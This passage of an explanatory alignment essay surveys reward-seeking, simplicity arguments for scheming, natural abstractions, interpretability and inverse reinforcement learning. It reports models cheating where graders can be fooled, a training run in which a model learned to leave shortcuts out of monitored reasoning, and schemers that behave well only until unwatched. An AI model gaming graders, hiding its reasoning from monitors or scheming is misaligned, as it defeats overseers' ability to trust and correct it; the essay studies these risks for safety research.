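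This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what these versions of o3 did, because the researchers changed the beliefs and the behaviour changed with them. The increase was larger on some tasks than on others. The evidence doesn't show whether simplicity was responsible, since reward-seeking may have spread because it was easy to learn or because it scored better wherever the graders could be fooled.

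*Why do models task game* (2026) reports a similar dependence in another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success influence whether it cheats on a task, which wouldn't happen if its cheating were a crude habit.

Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. This helps users, but a reward-seeker would also stop cheating once it expected the grader to notice. To tell whether the models' goal has changed, researchers would have to vary what the models believe about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

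### "Don't do it" and "don't mention it"

Developers can accidentally create a new rival goal when they penalise bad behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run in which the scoring process had access to this written reasoning.

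If a model's score drops when its reasoning discusses a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, but it then loses any reward they brought. It can also avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts and leaving them out of its reasoning. This second option therefore gets at least as much reward as the first, and more whenever a shortcut increases the reward.

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but the model was probably taking more of them, because features of its answers that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have thought the model was giving shortcuts up. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

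That comparison makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave some of its shortcuts unmentioned. The run wasn't part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

It is hard to say how much simplicity contributed. Leaving out a few words may be a smaller change for a network than learning to solve a problem properly. But leaving them out probably also received more reward, and that alone could explain the omission.

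### If any goal will do

Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both models would follow the grader in the tests. Schemers want reward as a means, and there is an argument that a preference for simplicity favours schemers in particular.

Carlsmith presents the argument as follows. A model that does the task for its own sake must have the task as its goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well now and gain power later. Training can therefore select a schemer with whichever goal is simplest, and among so many candidates, one is probably simpler than the task.

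Suppose again that the world-model keeps its concepts in a numbered list. In Carlsmith's illustration, the intended goal is number 12,634, reward is number 35,364, and some goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. In binary, the intended goal's number has 14 digits, reward's has 16, and any number up to 100 has at most 7. Specifying one of these scheming goals would therefore take at least 7 fewer bits than specifying the intended goal, and at least 9 fewer than specifying reward.

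Carlsmith thinks savings of this kind are probably negligible in a network with a trillion parameters. Whether they are depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. For the idealised learner, each bit saved doubles the odds, however large the rest of the network is, so even 7 bits would favour the schemer by 128 to one. Mingard and colleagues found a preference for simplicity of roughly this strength in small networks before training. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training a large model works this way, and nobody has shown that it does.

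If it does, though, we also have to count the bits for the schemer's other requirements, including whatever leads it from its real goal to the conclusion that it should behave well for now. The saving is only seven bits, less than one typed letter, so these requirements could easily use it up. A defender of the argument can reply that any capable model needs general planning ability anyway, and that a schemer gets its plan from the same machinery with almost no extra bits.

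The schemer also has to do more thinking while it works. Carlsmith thinks a model could plausibly see why it should behave well without much difficulty. Knowing when to stop behaving well is harder, because developers may be watching closely and setting traps. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a country where the police control much of what people read and constantly try to trick them into joining one. The schemer has to check often enough to catch its chance to stop behaving well, but checking too often leaves it less attention for the task and so lowers its score.

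A model could save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out from its goal for each task. But the stored conclusion would take up space, much as a goal does. Once the conclusion reliably produced good behaviour, training might keep it and discard the goal that led to it.

Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for some model. If training selected purely for simplicity among goals that score well, it should produce a schemer with that goal, even if every training task had been about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because a model's final goal probably depends on the path training takes. The maze agents provide some support for this doubt, since their preferences came largely from the objects they had trained on, but they were far too simple to scheme.

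If goals that are prominent in training are simpler for the model to adopt, that would rule out hydrogen as a goal. It would also make the intended task and the reward simpler, since they are among the most prominent things in training.

Caring about the work itself may also be an advantage. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. The one who loves it would probably stack better, because he would have developed a feel for bricks, while the other would have to rely on calculation. Carlsmith puts little weight on this, since people get tired and bored in ways that an AI may not.

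## Whether human concepts are short in a machine's own terms

Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer works only if the world-model already stores the concept as a single item. Otherwise, the critic has to build the concept from what the world-model does store, which could take up to a million parameters for honesty. So whether an intended goal is simple for a machine depends partly on the concepts it uses to represent the world.

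### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, expects machines to share most of our concepts. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, he says he thinks the physical world contains patterns that many kinds of mind will converge on, and that most human concepts are among them. He calls these patterns *natural abstractions*, and the claim is known as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

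Wentworth also has a theory about where such concepts come from. A water bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone across the room doesn't need the rest. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" makes this idea precise for worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is next to them. As information passes from one region to the next, noise destroys all of it except what each step preserves almost perfectly. Anyone trying to predict or change distant things can use only what survives, so different minds should end up with similar summaries.

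That last step is the least secure. At the time of the interview, Wentworth's mathematics covered how information spreads, but not yet which minds would adopt the resulting summaries as concepts. It also couldn't handle mathematical ideas such as groups, which he considers clearly natural.

Wentworth finds informal support in how fast babies learn words. If an image contains a million bits, there are N = 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^N ways to sort them into "apple" and "not apple". A learner with no preference among these sortings would need about N examples, but a baby needs one or two. Wentworth infers that babies favour certain groupings before anyone names them, and natural abstractions would explain which ones. The speed shows that babies have a strong inductive bias, but that bias could come from the design of human brains rather than the structure of the world, and then a machine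 might not share it.

The hypothesis allows for exceptions and vague edges. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists now count them as mammals. Wentworth says whales are near the edge of both groups. A whale's body shape is still easier to understand by comparing it with a fish, but its genes and metabolism, which biologists mostly study, are easier to understand by comparing it with other mammals. He would worry more about a word that left people constantly confused about what others meant by it.

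This matters for goals because people mostly care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. If a machine uses concepts similar to human ones, its designers can ignore nearly all the goals that could be stated in terms of physics.

### If machines use other concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers an extreme case in which the hypothesis is false and no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside the machine. Developers then couldn't give it human values or get it to follow instructions reliably as people mean them. *Corrigibility*, which roughly means letting people correct the system or shut it down, would fail too, unless that concept were natural even for a very alien mind. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would have its own idea of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted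 that idea and took fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside the AI would find only things that correlated loosely with concepts they recognised.

Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He attributes this view of AI concepts to Yudkowsky and gives it about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. In a less extreme version, a translation exists but is very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. The same problem arose for the reporter in the diamond vault, but with its answers rather than an AI's goals.

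An AI can predict how people use a concept without using that concept in its own reasoning. Suppose a four-year-old says that the government does bad things because it is full of Evil people, and that they should be replaced with Good people. An adult can follow this and guess what the child will say next, but wouldn't rely on the child's theory to choose a policy. Some people who reject the natural abstraction hypothesis expect powerful AI to understand us the way the adult understands the child.

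Wentworth gives the example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It can predict people, since they consist of fields too, but it does so without using human concepts. Somebody asks it to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. One reader objected that the AI could easily predict whether a person would call something "the company" or say that they accepted a plan. Another replied that this works while there is a person to predict. When nobody is there, the AI has to use an internal stand-in for human acceptance, which may match a real person only in the situations that training covered.

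A third reader gave the good answer that an AI trained to predict a philosopher's next word gets a great deal of practice at inferring the philosopher's opinions from the fields. That suggests even a very alien language model would have a fairly short pointer to "what this person would say". But the human simulator also reports what a person would say, so this pointer would be more useful for specifying the nearby concept than for specifying honesty.

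### Electrons, effort and other people's wants

Yudkowsky replied that he expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours where they serve purely to predict the natural world. It wouldn't surprise him, for example, to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts that have to do with possible actions.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to be least likely to share *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Whether a textbook is "easy to understand", for example, depends on how much effort the reader has to make, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allows that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI, but he counts both corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective.

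A reply in the discussion that followed gave "appealing" as an example of a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and even "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not reflective. Human values are reflective because much of what people want concerns their own emotional states, such as being happy or out of pain, and because they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot's only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe, that goal hardly depends on the robot's own mind.

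If Yudkowsky is right, an AI could learn chemistry from our textbooks and still have a poor grasp of kindness. That would answer another reader, who argued that an AI with enough of our concepts to use our science could probably learn our values too, while one with completely alien concepts couldn't use our science and would take decades or centuries to develop its own. Skade also expects an AI to share some of our concepts more than others. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that love and laughter are harder to learn for a mind without the brain circuitry behind them, and that "kindness" and "helpfulness" may be less natural than they seem to us. Skade still guesses that "helpfulness" won't be extremely complex for an AI.

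However, one person's mind is part of the outside world for everyone else. An AI doesn't have to feel effort to predict which textbook a student will give up on. One reader argued that an efficient model of people will contain their values as fairly explicit variables, because treating people as if they pursue goals makes them easier to predict. The same may hold for values that people haven't fully formed yet. When watching a young cousin grow up, this reader finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will come to value. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make.

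This is a persuasive argument that the concepts are present, especially in language models, which learn by predicting what people write. But it doesn't show that a model has only one concept of what a person wants. A good predictor would also represent what people say they value and what they choose, since both affect what people do next. The reader who made the argument also saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to match any of these by default.

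Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue the intended goal, even if a fairly short translation of it exists. He guessed that more of the disagreement came from this doubt. Wentworth mostly shares it, but hopes to set the goal in other ways, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and changing what it searches for.

The toy critic shows why both claims matter. It could refer to the truth with a short description, but believability still predicted reward better. Finding a representation of honesty inside a network would help answer Yudkowsky's doubts about translation, but it wouldn't show that training had made honesty the goal.

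### What researchers find inside networks

For years, many researchers thought that interpreting a network's individual neurons was hopeless, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could identify them.

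In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

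Many of the apparently unrelated things a neuron detects turn out to have a common origin. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw it only at the end of training.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either of two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

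Short descriptions also predict what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe each tested neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair.

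Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Scale may also be a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them, for each word or word fragment. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

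The more neurons a concept is spread over, the longer the pointer to it. In a network with a million neurons, 20 bits are enough to pick out one. Picking out a particular 100 takes about 1,470 bits, before we specify how much each one counts. That is still far less than a million bits, but it is about thirty times Carlsmith's 50. A concept spread over 100 neurons can therefore be much less simple than a neighbour that takes only ten, but neither has an advantage if both are spread equally widely.

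Different networks also seem to learn similar concepts, though at different levels of detail. Cammarata trained versions of the image network that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Earlier work on small language models found that different models learn largely the same features.

These findings count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's view. Wentworth quotes him as saying that whatever is inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is probably "incredibly alien" and wouldn't translate well into human thinking. Today's language models look much less alien. But the examples in this research are mostly concepts like cars, the Titanic and the state of Colorado, where even Yudkowsky expects overlap, so they are weak evidence about concepts like corrigibility or what someone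 wants. The networks also learned from text that people wrote or pictures that people had sorted into categories, so when two networks share a concept, both may have picked it up from us.

### A critic has less to learn from

In a comment on Skade's essay, Wentworth pointed out that if the world-model contains the right concepts, that is mainly a fact about the world-model rather than about the critic. Natural abstractions are patterns in the environment, and a world-model acquires them because it learns to predict the environment, whereas the critic learns to predict reward.

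Wentworth sees two ways for natural abstractions to affect the critic. The critic takes the world-model's representations as input, so it largely has to use the world-model's concepts. It may also learn any natural structure in the reward itself. But he expects it to have much less opportunity to learn rich concepts from reward, because a reward is a single number, while a sensor can deliver a whole image.

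A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Sixteen ratings could in principle be enough to select one concept out of 2⁵⁰, but a critic that had to learn a million-bit concept from ratings alone would need at least 300,000 of them. A critic can therefore learn from far fewer ratings if it reuses concepts that the world-model already contains. But the ratings reflect what the rater thought of the answers, so they may well select a concept about the rater.

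In practice, training does seem to reuse what a model has already learned. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned language models with those of the original models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in earlier training. The fine-tuned models had been trained in ways that made them misbehave, so this reuse can also serve an unwanted goal.

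Another reader replied to Wentworth that single-number scores can together convey a lot about a rich environment over a whole training run, especially if a capable judge assigns them. Developers increasingly have AI models score answers against written criteria, which can cover much more than whether a person preferred one answer to another. The reader compares this with how adults judge their own success using everything they know, including their ethical standards. This makes Wentworth's point less worrying for language models, but the extra structure comes from the judge and includes the judge's mistakes.

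Skade also thinks the critic may learn a messy combination of patterns that happen to predict reward, rather than a single concept. Such a critic might score the nice option highest among the few available in training, but score something very strange higher once the AI has many more options. He imagines an AI filling the universe with text resembling conversations in which people solve problems together. That is a guess, but the concern doesn't require the world-model to be alien, because a critic could combine human concepts in a way that no human would.

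### Manipulation and free will

An accurate world-model might also lack a human concept because the concept is confused. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that "manipulation" and "empowerment" seem simple only because we have a mistaken picture of free will.

In that picture, a person's choices begin with the person and have no earlier cause. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the press back through Ahmed's false belief to Bob's will and stop there, so we say Bob manipulated him. Empowering Ahmed means letting his own will accomplish more of what he wants. Corrigibility relies on the same picture. An AI could avoid being switched off by disabling the switch or by persuading its supervisor not to want to use it. We object to the persuasion because it seems to override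 the supervisor's will.

People's wants have causes, including their biology and what they happen to have heard. The better an AI can trace those causes, the less sense it makes to single out one as the start of a choice. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether they are respecting the pile's wishes, and Byrnes suspects that increasingly capable AIs will come to see people in much the same way.

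Byrnes looked for a better definition and didn't find one he could use. One option is to compare what someone ends up wanting with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even a plain fact can change what a person wants. Another is to require the AI not to care what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches our intuitions well, but he also wants AI to explain surprising truths, and doubts that it can do so without caring whether the listener understands. Because what we believe affects what we want, an AI that cared about this would be trying to influence both.

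People manage to be helpful with the mistaken picture, so an AI might too. But Byrnes fears that an AI would plan with its accurate model of people, and that its idea of manipulation would have no influence on the plan. He compares the mistaken picture to the way the moon seems to follow us at night. Someone at NASA can see the moon that way and still plot its orbit correctly, because they use physics at work. People who become good at influencing others also tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership, so a wish not to manipulate may not restrain them much.

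Some readers thought Byrnes had given up on the concept too soon. One defined deception without mentioning free will: A tells H something false or only partly true, H predictably forms a wrong belief, and H acts on it in a way that serves A. This definition is short, and a good world-model could represent every part of it. It covers Bob's lie, but not someone who changes what you want without giving you any false beliefs, which is the harder case for Byrnes.

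Another reader suggested starting from control theory, the mathematics of devices such as thermostats. A thermostat controls for a temperature if it keeps pushing the actual temperature towards the target. This gives a clear meaning to saying that a system "wants" something, even though the wanting has causes. Byrnes accepts that such definitions capture much of what we mean by wanting, but he objects that a brainwashed person can pursue the new goal just as effectively as the old one.

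Wentworth offered a reason to expect a natural concept of non-manipulation. A general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one problem could take over the parts working on others, the whole system would keep losing track of its goals. Any working mind must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth admits that the argument is frustrating, because it suggests that a solution exists but doesn't describe it.

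Byrnes answered that human brains don't have such separate parts. When you dry a wet sweater to wear tonight, you keep the evening in mind, so you don't choose a heat that would shrink it. Wentworth replied that people do lose sight of the larger goal. A third participant pointed out that people who need to buy food may set themselves a reminder, but don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. We don't know what keeps us from treating our future selves as objects to manipulate.

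Even if every capable mind has such a mechanism, it might not help people much. The parts of a mind can serve a goal that is already settled, but people are still working out what they want. Byrnes similarly argued that an AI that wants paperclips would resist attempts to change its goal, but that this would teach it nothing about how to help a person who is undecided.

Another reply is to replace "manipulation" with "legitimacy". A change of mind is legitimate if it comes from a process that you trust to improve your opinions. For example, many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust wants that arise that way. This definition doesn't require uncaused choices. But the reader who proposed it expects a full account of what counts as legitimate to be as complex as human values, so repairing the concept may also make its description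 much longer.

The most practical suggestion was to let people decide what counts as manipulation. A user could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to ask about borderline cases. An AI that really wanted to follow this instruction would use all its intelligence to notice violations. Another reader doubted that this would be enough if the AI also wanted, say, a world full of pink ponies. It could steer the user away from ever asking the awkward question, without doing anything the user would object to at the time. This may be a remote worry for an assistant that wants little else. But it means that avoiding "what this user would call manipulation" is close to a different goal, avoiding "what this user will notice and object to".

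### Listing values or pointing to them

Developers could try to avoid these difficulties by giving an AI human values directly. Skade quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, health, pleasure, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. Most of the items depend on some emotion or brain circuit that nobody fully understands, and Skade expects each one to be hard to instil in a mind that lacks that emotion or circuit. The AI would give no weight to any value missing from the list, and a longer list would take more bits to specify. Thirty values would take 1,500 bits if the world-model had a 50-bit pointer to each, and 30 million bits if the critic had to build each one using a million bits.

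The alternative is to point to the values indirectly. The AI already has a model of a particular person, so it could judge plans as that person would. One pointer then covers everything the person values, including things they would forget to list. Skade agrees that this is much less complex than a list.

It needs some additions, though. The pointer has to exclude urges that people would rather not have, since an AI that served those might supply endlessly addictive films. It also has to exclude wants that the AI created because they were easy to satisfy. Some decisions will be beyond anyone's present understanding, so the AI would have to consider what the person would think if they were wiser, and there are many ways to imagine someone wiser. Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is to act where these different ways agree and, for humanity as a whole, where different people's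 extrapolated values agree. Skade says nobody has yet specified it precisely.

These additions may not take many bits. If a full specification required ten yes-or-no decisions, choosing one of the 1,024 possible versions would take only ten bits beyond the basic pointer. But the other 1,023 versions would be just as short, so a preference for simplicity could favour the whole group over a list of values without helping to choose the right version.

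The researcher Charlie Steiner has argued that the natural abstraction hypothesis faces a similar problem because human values have too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some are more natural than others. On this view, the most natural abstraction is the one most efficient learners favour and the easiest to point to, and for human values it is probably a minimal model of what the various versions have in common.

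A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because it means an AI would not naturally learn the values we would want it to pursue. The essay's author answered that pursuing the minimal model would at least not endanger humanity's existence, which is a lot to assume without an argument. For example, what people say they want, what they choose and what they would want on reflection all include eating, but only the last might include eating less. An AI that kept only what all three share could lose what people would add on reflection.

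## Why a preference for simplicity cannot read values off behaviour

To identify what a person values, an AI needs some way to separate those values from the person's habits and mistakes. Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence, but people who want very different things can act the same way. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their measurements, so one might hope that an AI could infer people's values in the same way.

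### From actions back to wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring someone's reward function from what they do. A reward function scores how good each action or outcome is to them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds behaviour that earns it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the inverse approach to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and shows that economists had independently developed very similar mathematics.

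Engineers want to infer goals from behaviour because nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, though most people can demonstrate either. A robot that only copied the demonstration might fail in a different kitchen, whereas one that had worked out the goal could make a new plan. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

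To infer what people want from what they do, the method needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best action available, or close to it. That may be good enough for choosing routes, but people also forget things, plan badly and repeatedly fall for the same tricks. A learner that treats every mistake as a deliberate choice will wrongly infer that people wanted the result.

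### Four readings of a losing player

Ben and his sister play a game with four matches. They take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last match wins. Ben goes first. If he took one match he would win, because three would be left and he could take whatever his sister left. Instead he takes two every time, his sister takes the other two, and he loses.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p turns any reward into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the policy if

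p(R) = π.

At least four pairs are compatible with the way Ben plays.

| Reading | Reward | Planner | Advice from an AI that adopts this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to win and plays badly | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Picks the wrong move | Take one |
| He wants to lose and plays well | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | Picks the right move | Take two |
| He wants to do exactly what he does | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Take two |
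| He wants nothing | 0 for everything | Takes two, whatever the reward | None, since all moves are equally good |

The second reading isn't absurd, since many older brothers let a younger sister win. The last two are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit any behaviour and give no useful account of what Ben wants.

Gathering more evidence, for example by offering Ben £100 to win, would not show which reading is right. Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what Ben would do for £100 and what he would say if asked. If he takes one match even with £100 on offer, the third reading gives him a point for doing that, and the fourth has a planner that does it regardless. Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and carries out the policy.

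This is worse than the ambiguity researchers already knew about. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for instance, changes neither a rational person's behaviour nor their preferences. Watching someone in enough different environments can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity if we know they are perfectly rational, but not if we don't know how rational they are.

An AI also can't protect itself by hedging. The *regret* of a policy is how much reward it misses compared with the best policy. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy the AI could follow has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward. In Ben's game, "take one" has a regret of 2 if he wants to lose, and "take two" has a regret of 2 if he wants to win. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, exactly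 half the maximum. The theorem covers only the worst case, not how likely that case is.

### Why the degenerate readings are short

Giving the learner a simplicity prior usually removes results like this, but Mindermann and Armstrong's main claim is that it does not remove this one. They measure simplicity by the description length of the planner and the reward together. Their argument has two steps.

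First, no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can apply one to the other and get the policy, and the instruction to do that takes only a few bits, say a. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

Second, anyone who has the policy can build "he wants nothing" from it by adding a reward of zero and a planner that carries out the policy. If that takes b bits, then

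K(wants nothing) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

for every compatible pair (p, R), including the true one. Suppose the shortest program for everything Ben would ever do takes a billion bits, and a and b are 50 bits each. "He wants nothing" is then at most 100 bits longer than the shortest reading there is.

The same argument applies to "he wants to do exactly what he does" and to a third degenerate reading, in which Ben hates whatever he does and always picks what he hates most.

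A separate result covers the reversed reading. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then does what p would do. Flipping the sign twice changes nothing, so

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If the true reading of Ben's behaviour is that he wants to win, there is always a reading of about the same length in which he wants to lose, because the two differ by only a couple of minus signs.

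Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* sketches a proof that such a penalty doesn't rule out "he wants nothing", because running that explanation takes about as long as running the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because "he wants nothing" has the simplest possible reward and "he wants to do exactly what he does" has a very simple planner.

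### What is proved and what is argued

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| The degenerate readings are within c bits of the shortest | Proved for languages in which the conversions above cost at most c bits |
| The true reading and its reverse are within c bits of each other | Proved for the same languages |
| The true reading is much longer than the shortest | Argued, and labelled a conjecture |

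Mindermann and Armstrong call a language "reasonable" if c seems low. This condition is needed to rule out languages designed to express the true reading as the single symbol 0. It is easy to meet, since an ordinary programming language can express a minus sign or a search for the highest number in a few characters.

The fourth claim matters most, because the proved claims still allow a preference for simplicity to pick out the true reading. If the true reading happened to be the shortest, it could be within c bits of the degenerate ones and still be far more probable, since a reading 100 bits shorter is about 10³⁰ times as probable under the standard prior.

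The main argument that the true reading isn't the shortest is that it must encode Ben's biases. Anyone who has his true planner and reward can calculate how much reward each of his decisions loses him, so the pair must contain a complete map of his mistakes. For a real person that map is intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate readings need no such map. If Ben wants nothing, for example, no decision loses him any reward. If the map took a million bits that nobody could work out from the policy, the true reading would be about a million bits longer than "he wants nothing", and a learner with a simplicity prior would never choose it.

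Mindermann and Armstrong add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so any particular map from behaviour to wants reflects choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. They also point out that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to derive wants from behaviour without finding one.

Critics have replied that this shows only that the true reading is long. Ben's behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest way to generate it might be to simulate someone who wants things and plans imperfectly, in which case the description of his mistakes would add no length. The critics add that a similar argument would undermine physics. The history of the universe can be split into laws and starting conditions, but also into an empty start and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. If physicists can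 trust simplicity to reject the second split, the critics see no reason why psychologists can't trust it too.

The critics are right that the conjecture remains unproved, but the two cases differ. The laws of physics seem to be the same whatever state the universe starts in, whereas few people expect to find a single reward function in the brain that drives everything a person does. The shortest program for Ben's behaviour would more likely describe many interacting circuits, and somebody would still have to decide which of them count as wants and which as mistakes.

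Looking inside his head might help with that decision. The same appendices describe a poker player, Alice, whose very strong hand can be beaten only by one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the pair. The first explanation looks right if we find that she estimates the odds from the cards, and the second if she estimates them from Bob's manner. But we can find this out only if we can tell which parts of her brain represent cards, Bob and winning. Armstrong has since argued that even a person's full algorithm doesn't determine their reward without further assumptions.

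### Telling the learner what people wanted

In a note introducing a post by Armstrong, Rohin Shah considers whether machine learning could learn biases and rewards together, and summarises the answer as "Not without more assumptions." Labelled examples are a natural way to supply those assumptions.

Byrnes defended this approach in the comments on Armstrong's post *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*. He compared learning what motivation is to learning what a doorknob is. Nobody needs a definition of "doorknob", because after ten clear examples you notice what they have in common and attach the word to it. He thought an alien could learn "human motivation" in much the same way, from ten labelled examples plus a lot of unlabelled information about people. One example might be that somebody in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do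 X. The alien would be unsure about odd cases, but people are unsure about those too.

Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are an observer's interpretations of an agent, and two very different interpretations can be equally valid. Byrnes didn't dispute the theorem. He thought it showed that there is no best way to force people into a planner-and-reward model, and he thought a learner could form a loose concept of wanting without such a model.

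The label "Ben wanted to win on Tuesday" rules out all the readings in the table except the first. But it doesn't rule out "on Tuesday he wanted to win, and the rest of the time he wants to do exactly what he does", which is only slightly longer than the degenerate reading it replaces. Each new label excludes some of these patched readings and leaves others, much as each green emerald is still consistent with some version of "grue". Labels narrow down the readings quickly only if the learner already finds "wanting to win" a more natural idea than the patch. Ten yes-or-no labels are enough only if the right concept is among the learner's first thousand or so guesses.

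Labels can help a great deal in a narrow setting, even when the learner has no such head start. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on behaviour from many tasks, each labelled with its true reward, and then used it to infer the reward in new tasks. They prove that with unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, the method gets as close to the true reward as the behaviour allows.

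In the experiments, a simulated robot arm demonstrated its goal, often badly. In one version it reached for a point on the opposite side from its goal, so a method that assumed competence would infer a goal on the wrong side. The trained network still did well, because the error was consistent and the labelled tasks showed how to correct for it. In another version the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but only gestured towards the goal. A second robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

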